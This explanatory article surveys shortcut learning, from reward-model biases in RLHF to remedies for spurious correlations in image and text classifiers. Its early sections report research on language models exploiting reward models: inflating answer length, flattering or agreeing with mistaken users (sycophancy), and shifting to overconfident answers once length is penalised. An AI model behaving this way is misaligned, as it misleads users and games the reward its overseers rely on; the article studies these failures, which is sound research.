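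| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs where the longer answer was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between reward and length, for answers to the same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average answer length before and after training | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the gain in reward not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

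A small imbalance in the data became a strong correlation in the reward model. The reward models had low confidence on most of their training pairs, and their high-confidence predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer answer. This resembles a classifier learning the easiest feature first.

The researchers then replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone, up to a target. Language models acting as judges preferred the resulting WebGPT answers to those of the original model 56% of the time, compared with 58% when training used the learned reward. Any preference the judges had for long answers can't fully explain this result, because picking the longest of eight answers from the original model gave even longer text and won only 48% of the time. Training for length must have improved the answers in other ways, perhaps because a penalty for diverging from the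 original model discouraged padding.

Balancing the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often had mixed results. On Stack, it nearly removed the correlation with length, and the judges preferred the new model's answers even though they were much shorter. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to chance. On RLCD, the correlation with length hardly changed.

### Agreeable answers

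Sycophancy is the tendency of a language model to agree with or flatter its user when it should not. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for a source of this tendency in 15,000 human comparisons from HH-RLHF, a dataset published by the AI company Anthropic. GPT-4 compared each pair of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model then predicted people's choices from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors that people would prefer an answer. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred, but no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about six percentage points.

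Researchers also tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that came with an explanation usually scored higher than the false answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time. These figures overstate the problem for ordinary answers, because the researchers had picked each false answer from 4,096 attempts as the one that a similar reward model scored highest.

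Training can amplify a small preference for agreement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed this for the usual kind of reward model, which assumes that the first of two answers wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))),

where r₁ and r₂ are their rewards. Ideal training then multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(βr) and rescales the results to add up to one. The number β measures how strongly training pursues reward.

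Suppose raters prefer agreement to correction 60% of the time, and all agreeing answers receive one reward and all corrections receive another. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^β. A model that agreed with a false claim 20% of the time before training would agree 27% of the time afterward if β is 1, 65% if β is 5, and 94% if β is 10.

Shapira and colleagues also measured how often reward models score agreement above correction. They took prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer and had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Agreement had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

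### Are the raters to blame?

Two papers from autumn 2026 suggest that human preferences explain less sycophancy than many researchers had assumed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how much each answer supported the user. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers from competing models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries.

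Much of this preference was reasonable, because the user was right. But when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. A reward model could therefore learn to reward quite different responses to a mistaken user, depending on who the raters were and what they judged.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage of three open language models, using three benchmarks. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. This is good evidence that much of the behaviour comes from earlier stages, in which models learn to imitate text and example answers. It is weaker evidence about reward models,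 because the three models learned directly from preference comparisons, without a separate reward model.

Replacing human raters with automated ones doesn't necessarily help. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a language model chose between answers under written principles that explicitly discourage sycophancy, but a reward model fitted to those choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight. The reward model scored named qualities separately, so the researchers could see that weight and turn it into a penalty. This made the reward less sensitive to users' stated opinions.

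### Reward models in 2026

Newer reward models can be biased against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. They expected an unbiased model to choose a correct solution over a wrong one equally often whether the correct solution was short or long. The oldest model did much better when the correct solution was long. Several newer ones, whose makers had tried to remove the preference for length, did worse when it was long, and sometimes preferred a concise wrong solution to a long correct one.

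Agreement with the user was still a problem in all five. When the researchers added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that a reward model could otherwise answer correctly, the models favoured the suggestion 24 to 63% of the time.

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove each bias by finding a direction for it in the reward model's internal numbers and subtracting that direction. This worked fairly well for length, but for agreement it couldn't reduce support for wrong suggestions without also reducing support for correct ones or causing other harm. Length is probably easier to separate from quality than agreement is. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists other surface features that can affect rewards, including exclamation marks, bold text and words repeated from the question.

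Correcting one bias can also make something else worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty for length. Its average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while its average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. The same training without the penalty changed neither accuracy nor confidence. The researchers conclude that the model had switched from exploiting length to exploiting confidence. The penalty clearly did harm, but this explanation is less certain, because shorter answers also leave less room to work out a fact.

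### Where the comparison with classifiers weakens

The labels on the cow and camel photographs were all correct, so a classifier that judged by the ground had learned the wrong rule. But a preference label only records which answer someone chose, and that person may really have preferred the longer one. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that extra length can carry useful information. If raters value length for its own sake, a reward model that favours it has predicted their choices correctly, and more comparisons from the same raters will show the same pattern. A shortcut is easier to prove on the maths problems, where a long answer is right or wrong whatever anyone prefers.

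An agent's actions also affect what it sees next, whereas a classifier's labels don't change the photographs it is shown. Langosco and colleagues note that every change in an agent's behaviour shifts its training data. Training can likewise lead a language model to write answers unlike those its reward model learned from. In WebGPT, the answers that people compared averaged 169 tokens, but the language model's answers averaged 230 after training. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the original comparisons doesn't measure how well the reward model judges this new mix of answers.

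Lamparth and colleagues proved a stronger version of this point. They constructed cases that shared a reward model, a correction and test data, and differed only in the language model at the start of training. The correction succeeded in one case, shifted the bias elsewhere in another, and removed something useful in a third. No score computed on the fixed test data could distinguish these cases, even if it used the true quality of every answer. Developers have to train a language model on the corrected reward, or at least use that reward to select its answers, and then check the results for other biases too. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed came with all the evidence needed to show that it had removed a bias without creating another.

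## How far can better data or training methods remove shortcuts?

Removing a shortcut takes information that the original labels don't contain. For the cows and camels, two photographs with swapped backgrounds would supply it. For larger datasets, researchers have tried labelling the shortcut in every example, comparing data from several places, and relying on assumptions about what networks learn first.

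Many researchers have tested their remedies on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures. In the standard training set, the background matches the type of bird 95% of the time. Bird type and background together define four groups, and researchers usually measure success by worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

### Training with labelled groups

Ordinary training lowers the average loss over all examples, so a group with 1% of the examples has little influence. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) instead minimises the loss of the worst group,

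max over g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where the sum covers the n_g examples in group g. Of the two models that tied at 95.55% on a held-out test, group DRO would favour the one that ignores the shortcut.

Training on only the worst group at each step can be unstable, so the usual algorithm keeps a weight for every group. At each step it measures the groups' losses, raises the weights of groups with large losses, and adjusts the network to lower the weighted sum of the losses.

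A large network can defeat group DRO by memorising the small groups, as it can in ordinary training. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* explains that the method's developers countered this with strong weight decay and early stopping. They also added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where C is a constant and n_g is the number of images in the group. For groups of 392 and 8 images, this term is seven times as large for the smaller group, so training gives that group more weight.

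Deep feature reweighting retrains only the network's last layer. It assumes that the earlier layers have already learned to extract the intended feature and that the last layer gives the shortcut too much weight. Developers first train the whole network in the usual way. They then freeze every layer but the last and retrain that layer on a set with equal numbers of examples from each group, preferably examples the network hasn't trained on. In this set, the background no longer predicts the bird. The method needs group labels only for enough examples to build the balanced set, whereas group DRO needs them for every training example.

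In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary training with group DRO on two versions of Waterbirds. When the background was strongly linked to the bird, worst-group accuracy was 68% with ordinary training and 79% with group DRO. When they reduced the link to zero, the figures were 84% and 87%. Removing the link therefore improved on ordinary training with biased data by 16 points, compared with 11 points for switching to group DRO. The reproducibility study reports that last-layer retraining did about as well as group DRO in experiments by the developers of last-layer retraining, who used a balanced set a quarter the size of the training set.

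### Comparing environments

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), proposed by Arjovsky and colleagues, uses data from several environments, such as countries or hospitals, instead of group labels. Suppose cows and camels are equally common, and each appears on its usual ground, grass for cows and sand for camels, in 80% of photographs from one country and 90% of those from another. A picture with grass then shows a cow with a probability of 0.8 in the first country and 0.9 in the second. A classifier that judges by the ground can't have the right confidence in both. Trained on equal numbers of pictures from each, it will settle on 0.85, which is too high for the first country and too low for the second. A classifier that judges by the animal doesn't have this problem. IRM therefore adds a penalty when the final layer that works best in one environment is not also the best in the others.

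Independent comparisons of such methods have had mixed results. DomainBed (2021), by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, is a collection of image tests that gives competing methods the same tuning effort. The reproducibility study lists it among several benchmarks on which carefully run ordinary training sometimes did as well as the specialised methods or better.

Zhou and colleagues offer one explanation, which is that the environments may be too similar. They analysed a linear model with normally distributed features in which the link between shortcut and label varies between environments. If the link is the same everywhere, no amount of data can identify the intended features. If it varies enough, recovery becomes possible once the number of examples per environment reaches a threshold proportional to

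k(d − k)/(E·γ²),

where d is the number of features, k the number of intended ones, E the number of environments, and γ a measure of how much the environments differ. Multiplying by E gives the total number of examples, which doesn't depend on how many environments they come from. Halving γ quadruples it. Two very different hospitals can therefore be more useful than ten similar ones.

That conclusion holds only if the environments vary every spurious feature. To guarantee this, Zhou and colleagues use a condition that requires at least d − k + 1 environments, where d is the total number of features and k is the number of intended ones. With 20 features, four of them intended, that would be 17 environments. In their simulations of this size, four environments could be enough to recover all the intended features, so the condition is stricter than some problems require.

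Even with enough data, a practical algorithm may not find the intended features. Exhaustive search, which tries every possible set of features, takes 4,845 attempts to choose four features out of 20, but about 10²⁷ to choose 20 out of 200. In the simulations, it needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best fast method. Zhou and colleagues also constructed problems that exhaustive search can solve with a moderate amount of data but no fast algorithm can, if a related search problem is as hard as they assume. These problems are worst cases, and real photographs may be easier.

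They also tested IRM on coloured digits. When the relationship between colour and label differed strongly between environments, worst-group accuracy was 84% with IRM and 76% with ordinary training. When the relationship was the same in every environment, accuracy was 61% with IRM and 54% with ordinary training. In theory, IRM can't identify the shortcut in that case, so part of its advantage probably comes from something else, such as general regularisation of the network.

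### Learning from early mistakes

A network's early mistakes can substitute for missing group labels. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a network briefly, then gives the training examples it got wrong more weight when training a second network. Suppose 950 of 1,000 examples align with the shortcut and 50 conflict with it, and the first network gets 99% of the aligned examples right but only 30% of the conflicting ones. It makes about 10 errors on aligned examples and 35 on conflicting ones. If the second run counts each of these misclassified examples 20 times, the conflicting examples rise from 5% to about 39% of the total weight. The first run has to stop before the network memorises the conflicting examples, because JTT can't identify them once the network gets them right.

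Fazla and Hashemi make the first network more dependent on the shortcut by increasing the weight of the examples that are easiest for it after each pass through the data. They then freeze this network and train a second one, adding the first network's log probabilities to the second's scores. The second network learns little from examples the first already predicts confidently and correctly, so it learns mainly from examples the shortcut doesn't explain.

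They use the two networks to score the difficulty of the bird and the background separately, and use the scores to choose training pictures. An ordinary network trained on the chosen 10% of Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy 11.33% higher than one trained in the standard way. This approach needs no group labels but assumes that the easiest feature is the shortcut. If the intended feature were easier, the first network would learn that instead, and the second would be pushed away from it.

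### Evening out the margins

Puli and colleagues avoid having to guess which examples conflict by using losses that favour equal margins. One of these adds a penalty on the squared score to the log loss:

log(1 + exp(−m)) + λm²,

where m is the margin. With λ at 0.1, this loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.2 and rises on either side, so a network does best by giving every example that margin.

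The linear example with inputs 10z and y shows why the uniform-margin theorem holds. Aligned examples have a margin of w₂ + 10w₁ and conflicting ones have a margin of w₂ − 10w₁, where w₁ is the weight on the shortcut and w₂ is the weight on the intended feature. The two margins are equal only if w₁ is zero. When the input also contains noise, each example adds an equation that the weights must satisfy, so the theorem requires more examples than weights.

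The result depends on having at least one example in which the shortcut conflicts with the label. If the shortcut always matched the label, as the ground did for the cows and camels, relying on the shortcut alone would also give equal margins. The argument also requires the intended feature to determine the label every time, so it doesn't cover photographs in which the animal is too distant to identify.

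Puli and colleagues tested these losses on Waterbirds and on the blond-hair task, which uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They tuned every method twice, once with group labels on the validation images and once without. The table gives worst-group accuracy. The "capped" loss follows the log loss up to a chosen margin and then rises.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned with group labels | Waterbirds, tuned without | CelebA, tuned with group labels | CelebA, tuned without |
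|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.8% | 69.1% | 72.8% | 57.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 71.7% | 71.7% | 75.2% | 53.3% |
| Squared-score penalty | 80.5% | 78.7% | 81.4% | 70.3% |
| Capped loss | 75.9% | 74.5% | 81.1% | 76.7% |

When tuned without group labels, JTT did worse on CelebA than ordinary training. It doesn't use these labels during training, but it still depends on them for choosing its settings. Models trained with the new loss functions lost less accuracy when tuned without group labels.

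Each figure averages only two training runs, and a competing method's results can depend heavily on its settings. Puli and colleagues note that another two-stage method did worse in their tests than in its original paper, which used an unusually large weight decay. The theorem also doesn't directly cover these networks. When a network has more weights than training examples, many solutions can have equal margins, and some may use the shortcut.

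### Changing the training data

The most direct remedy is to add training examples in which the shortcut fails. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of CoinRun levels made a large difference, and so did adding pairs like those in HANS to the training data for sentence classifiers. Testing on data from sources not used in training, or removing benchmark questions that can be answered without the image, can reveal a problem, but neither gives the model new examples to learn from.

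Developers who already have some conflicting examples can balance the groups by giving the rare ones more weight or by discarding common ones. Puli and colleagues point out that, in a linear model that can classify every training example correctly, weighting leads to the same max-margin solution as ordinary training, because every example must satisfy the margin condition whatever its weight. Discarding examples removes some of these conditions and can change the solution, but a smaller training set is easier to overfit.

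Balancing also removes only the patterns it targets. *Fighting Bias with Bias* (Reif and Schwartz, 2023) cites an argument by Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) that a dataset may never be completely free of exploitable patterns. The code words that Feng and colleagues planted in SNLI show why. Each word was equally common under every label, but a pair of words identified the label. A vocabulary of 10,000 words has about 50 million possible pairs, and balancing those would still leave combinations of three. If developers could balance every combination, nothing in the text, including its meaning, would predict the label.

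Adding data from more sources helps only if it breaks the link between source and label. In the mammogram study by Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues, adding normal as well as abnormal images from each outside source would have made the source less predictive of the label.

### Amplifying a bias to measure robustness

Reif and Schwartz argue that balancing a dataset can hide a weakness in a training method. If the remaining patterns are subtle, researchers can't easily tell whether a model ignores them. Reif and Schwartz therefore propose making the bias stronger in an experimental training set and testing on examples that go against it. They don't recommend collecting biased data for models that people will use.

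Researchers tried three ways of finding examples that go against a bias. The first picks examples that a model keeps getting wrong during training. The second picks examples that are hard for a model given only part of the input. The third groups similar examples and picks those whose label differs from the most common one in their group. For each method, the researchers removed the selected examples from the training set and tested models only on examples of that kind.

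The table shows the accuracy of a large language classifier, RoBERTa, on the three resulting tests from MultiNLI. The biased sets kept 79% of the training pairs, so Reif and Schwartz also trained on random sets of the same size.

| Training set | Examples hard to learn | Examples hard from the hypothesis alone | Examples with a minority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 59.9% | 79.7% | 71.9% |
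| Random 79% | 59.5% | 79.7% | 71.9% |
| Biased 79% | 51.7% | 68.2% | 50.5% |

Models trained on the random sets did about as well as those trained on the full data, so the losses came from which pairs were missing. The models trained on biased data still scored about 88% on the ordinary test, compared with 90.4% for the full set. Some of the selected examples may be difficult or wrongly labelled, but that would affect all three rows.

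The results also show how much even a strong pretrained model depends on seeing conflicting examples in training. Restoring a few of the removed examples helped a lot, but further gains required many more. Standard methods for reducing bias gave little or no improvement on the biased sets. This was a harsh test, because Reif and Schwartz had removed all the conflicting examples they could identify, which left few for methods that give such examples more weight.

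### Suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another

Waterbirds has one planted shortcut, but real images often have several. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset for studying two shortcuts at once. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each picture has a city or country background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training set, the background and the object each independently match the car 95% of the time, so both match in 90.25% of pictures and neither matches in 0.25%.

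The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell when one or both shortcuts pointed to the wrong answer, compared with accuracy on pictures in the training proportions. The first column lists the labels available for training.

| Method and shortcut labels | Wrong background | Wrong object | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, none | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
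| Group DRO, object only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last-layer retraining, background only | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| Last-layer retraining, object only | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |
| Last-layer retraining, both | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |

Group DRO with background labels made the network much less dependent on the background, but it more than doubled the drop in accuracy caused by an object that didn't match the car. The object still matched the car 95% of the time, so the network could use it in place of the background. A test that varied only the background would have shown the improvement and missed the larger drop.

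Labels for only one shortcut still helped in the hardest case, when both shortcuts were wrong. Accuracy dropped 56.5 points under group DRO with background labels, compared with 69.2 under ordinary training, so a strengthened second shortcut doesn't necessarily cancel the benefit. With labels for both shortcuts, the drop was only 16.4 points, but accuracy on pictures mixed in the same proportions as the training data fell from 97.6% to 91.6%.

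Methods that guess the groups from early mistakes had a similar problem. After one pass through the data, an ordinary network's answers agreed with the background 82.6% of the time and with the object 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. JTT, one such method, reduced dependence on the background and increased dependence on the object when it collected errors after one pass, but did the opposite when it collected them after two.

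Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet. Many training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark, and adding a similar watermark to all the test pictures cut the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 49.4%. Training meant to reduce dependence on texture or background seemed to increase dependence on the watermark, because adding the watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30. But ImageNet has only 50 test pictures of cartons, so the six-point difference amounts to three pictures. The UrbanCars results are much better evidence that shortcuts can replace one another.

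Their own remedy is to train a separate last layer for each kind of artificial change to the images, such as a swapped background. Another small classifier predicts which change is present and uses that to combine the layers' outputs. On UrbanCars, accuracy fell by only 5.9 points when both shortcuts were misleading. The method doesn't need a shortcut label for each image, but developers have to know what the shortcuts are to create the changes.

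### Finding shortcuts nobody has listed

Automated methods can suggest shortcuts that developers haven't thought of. *UNMASK* does this for text classifiers. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes superficial patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. The method then uses statistical tests to keep only the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data.

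A pattern can be associated with a label in a dataset without the classifier using it. In MultiNLI, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears, but a classifier might ignore the word. *UNMASK* therefore has a language model remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and a second model checks the edit. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls consistently, the method counts the pattern as a shortcut. The same programs then sort training examples into groups for last-layer retraining.

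One approach is to find patterns in the training data, test whether a model uses them, and retrain the model using those patterns. On MultiNLI, the tests confirmed that BERT used nine of ten patterns and RoBERTa used six, and retraining raised accuracy on HANS by up to 12.58 points. On a collection of online comments, the approach matched the 70.1% worst-group accuracy of last-layer retraining with human labels. For sentiment classifiers, it found patterns in the data but no evidence that the models used them, and retraining on those patterns didn't help.

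The edits are stronger evidence than correlations, but they don't isolate every pattern. When several patterns appear in the same text, the standard procedure removes them together, so any given one may not be what changed the answer. The method can also miss shortcuts that the language model doesn't propose or that a short program can't express, such as a publisher's overall style.

In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) look for shortcuts by examining a trained image classifier's mistakes. They split the network's internal activity into a small number of components, which they call concepts, such as feathers or open sea. For each misclassified image, they calculate how that activity would have to change to bring the network closer to the right answer.

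Suppose the network mistakes a water bird on land for a land bird. The bird is already visible, so if the correction adds "sea", the network was probably relying on the background. If the network mistakes a land bird on water for a water bird, the correction should remove "sea". A concept gets a high score if corrections often add it for the first kind of error and remove it for the second.

On Waterbirds, high-scoring concepts mostly corresponded to backgrounds. Suppressing these concepts raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17.9 points without retraining the network. On CelebA, the gain was up to 10.4 points, but the concepts matched gender only weakly. Vitry and colleagues suggest that the network may use other misleading features, or that their method can't represent something as complex as gender in one concept.

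The search works without shortcut labels, but only if the classifier makes mistakes on the audit pictures. If every cow in those pictures stands on grass and every camel on sand, a classifier that relies on the ground will make none. Developers would first have to find pictures of cows off grass or camels off sand.

In 2025, researchers also proposed a way to build evaluation sets without shortcuts. They suggested training a varied collection of models on the data and comparing the features the models learn. Checking every possible feature is impossible because the number of combinations grows exponentially, and changing one part of an image can change its correct label. A more varied collection should reveal more of the possible shortcuts, but it could still miss one that none of its models can learn. For example, a collection of convolutional networks would have missed the location shortcut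 in the star and moon images.

### When conflicting examples are very rare

The reproducibility study tested several remedies with very few conflicting examples, meaning images in which the shortcut and the label disagree. Most of its datasets had 800 training and 200 validation images. In the versions in the first four rows of the table, the shortcut matched the label 98% of the time, so each of the two conflicting groups had eight training and two validation images. The fifth dataset, microscope images of ovarian follicles, had at least 93 training images in every group. The table gives worst-group accuracy. Last-layer retraining and group DRO used correct group labels.

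| Task and shortcut | Uncorrected | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Smiling; strength of a watermark | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 51.2% |
| Blond hair; gender | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 52.1% |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital's colour tint | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 45.9% |
| Follicle stage; follicle size | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

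The method in the last column is counterfactual knowledge distillation. An image generator changes each picture until the biased network changes its answer, and a teacher then judges whether the true class has changed too. If only the watermark has changed, the altered picture keeps its original label and is added to the training set as a new conflicting example.

This method had the best average results, but its teacher gave it information that the other methods lacked. In practice the teacher should be a human expert, but in the study it was a network trained on a balanced version of the data. Last-layer retraining was also at a disadvantage, because it reused training images to keep the comparison equal. In most cases the network already classified all 32 of them correctly, so there was almost no error left to learn from. Last-layer retraining did better on the follicles, where the network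 still made mistakes on the balanced set, which fits this explanation.

Small validation groups also made it hard to choose the best version of a model. With two validation images in a group, accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model that is right on 30% of such images has a 9% chance of getting both right. If a developer tries 20 equally poor versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one gets both right is about 85%. In the study, validation scores often led to the wrong choice. For one method tested on hair colour, the scores were higher when an early layer was corrected, but correcting a later layer worked better on the large test set.

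The researchers also tried to replace the human group labels by clustering maps that show which image regions influenced the network. They couldn't obtain usable groups for four of the nine dataset versions. In one version of the smiling task, only 20% of the images that the procedure assigned to a conflicting group belonged there. The procedure was consistently accurate only for the artificial squares, where the shortcut was the brightness of the background.
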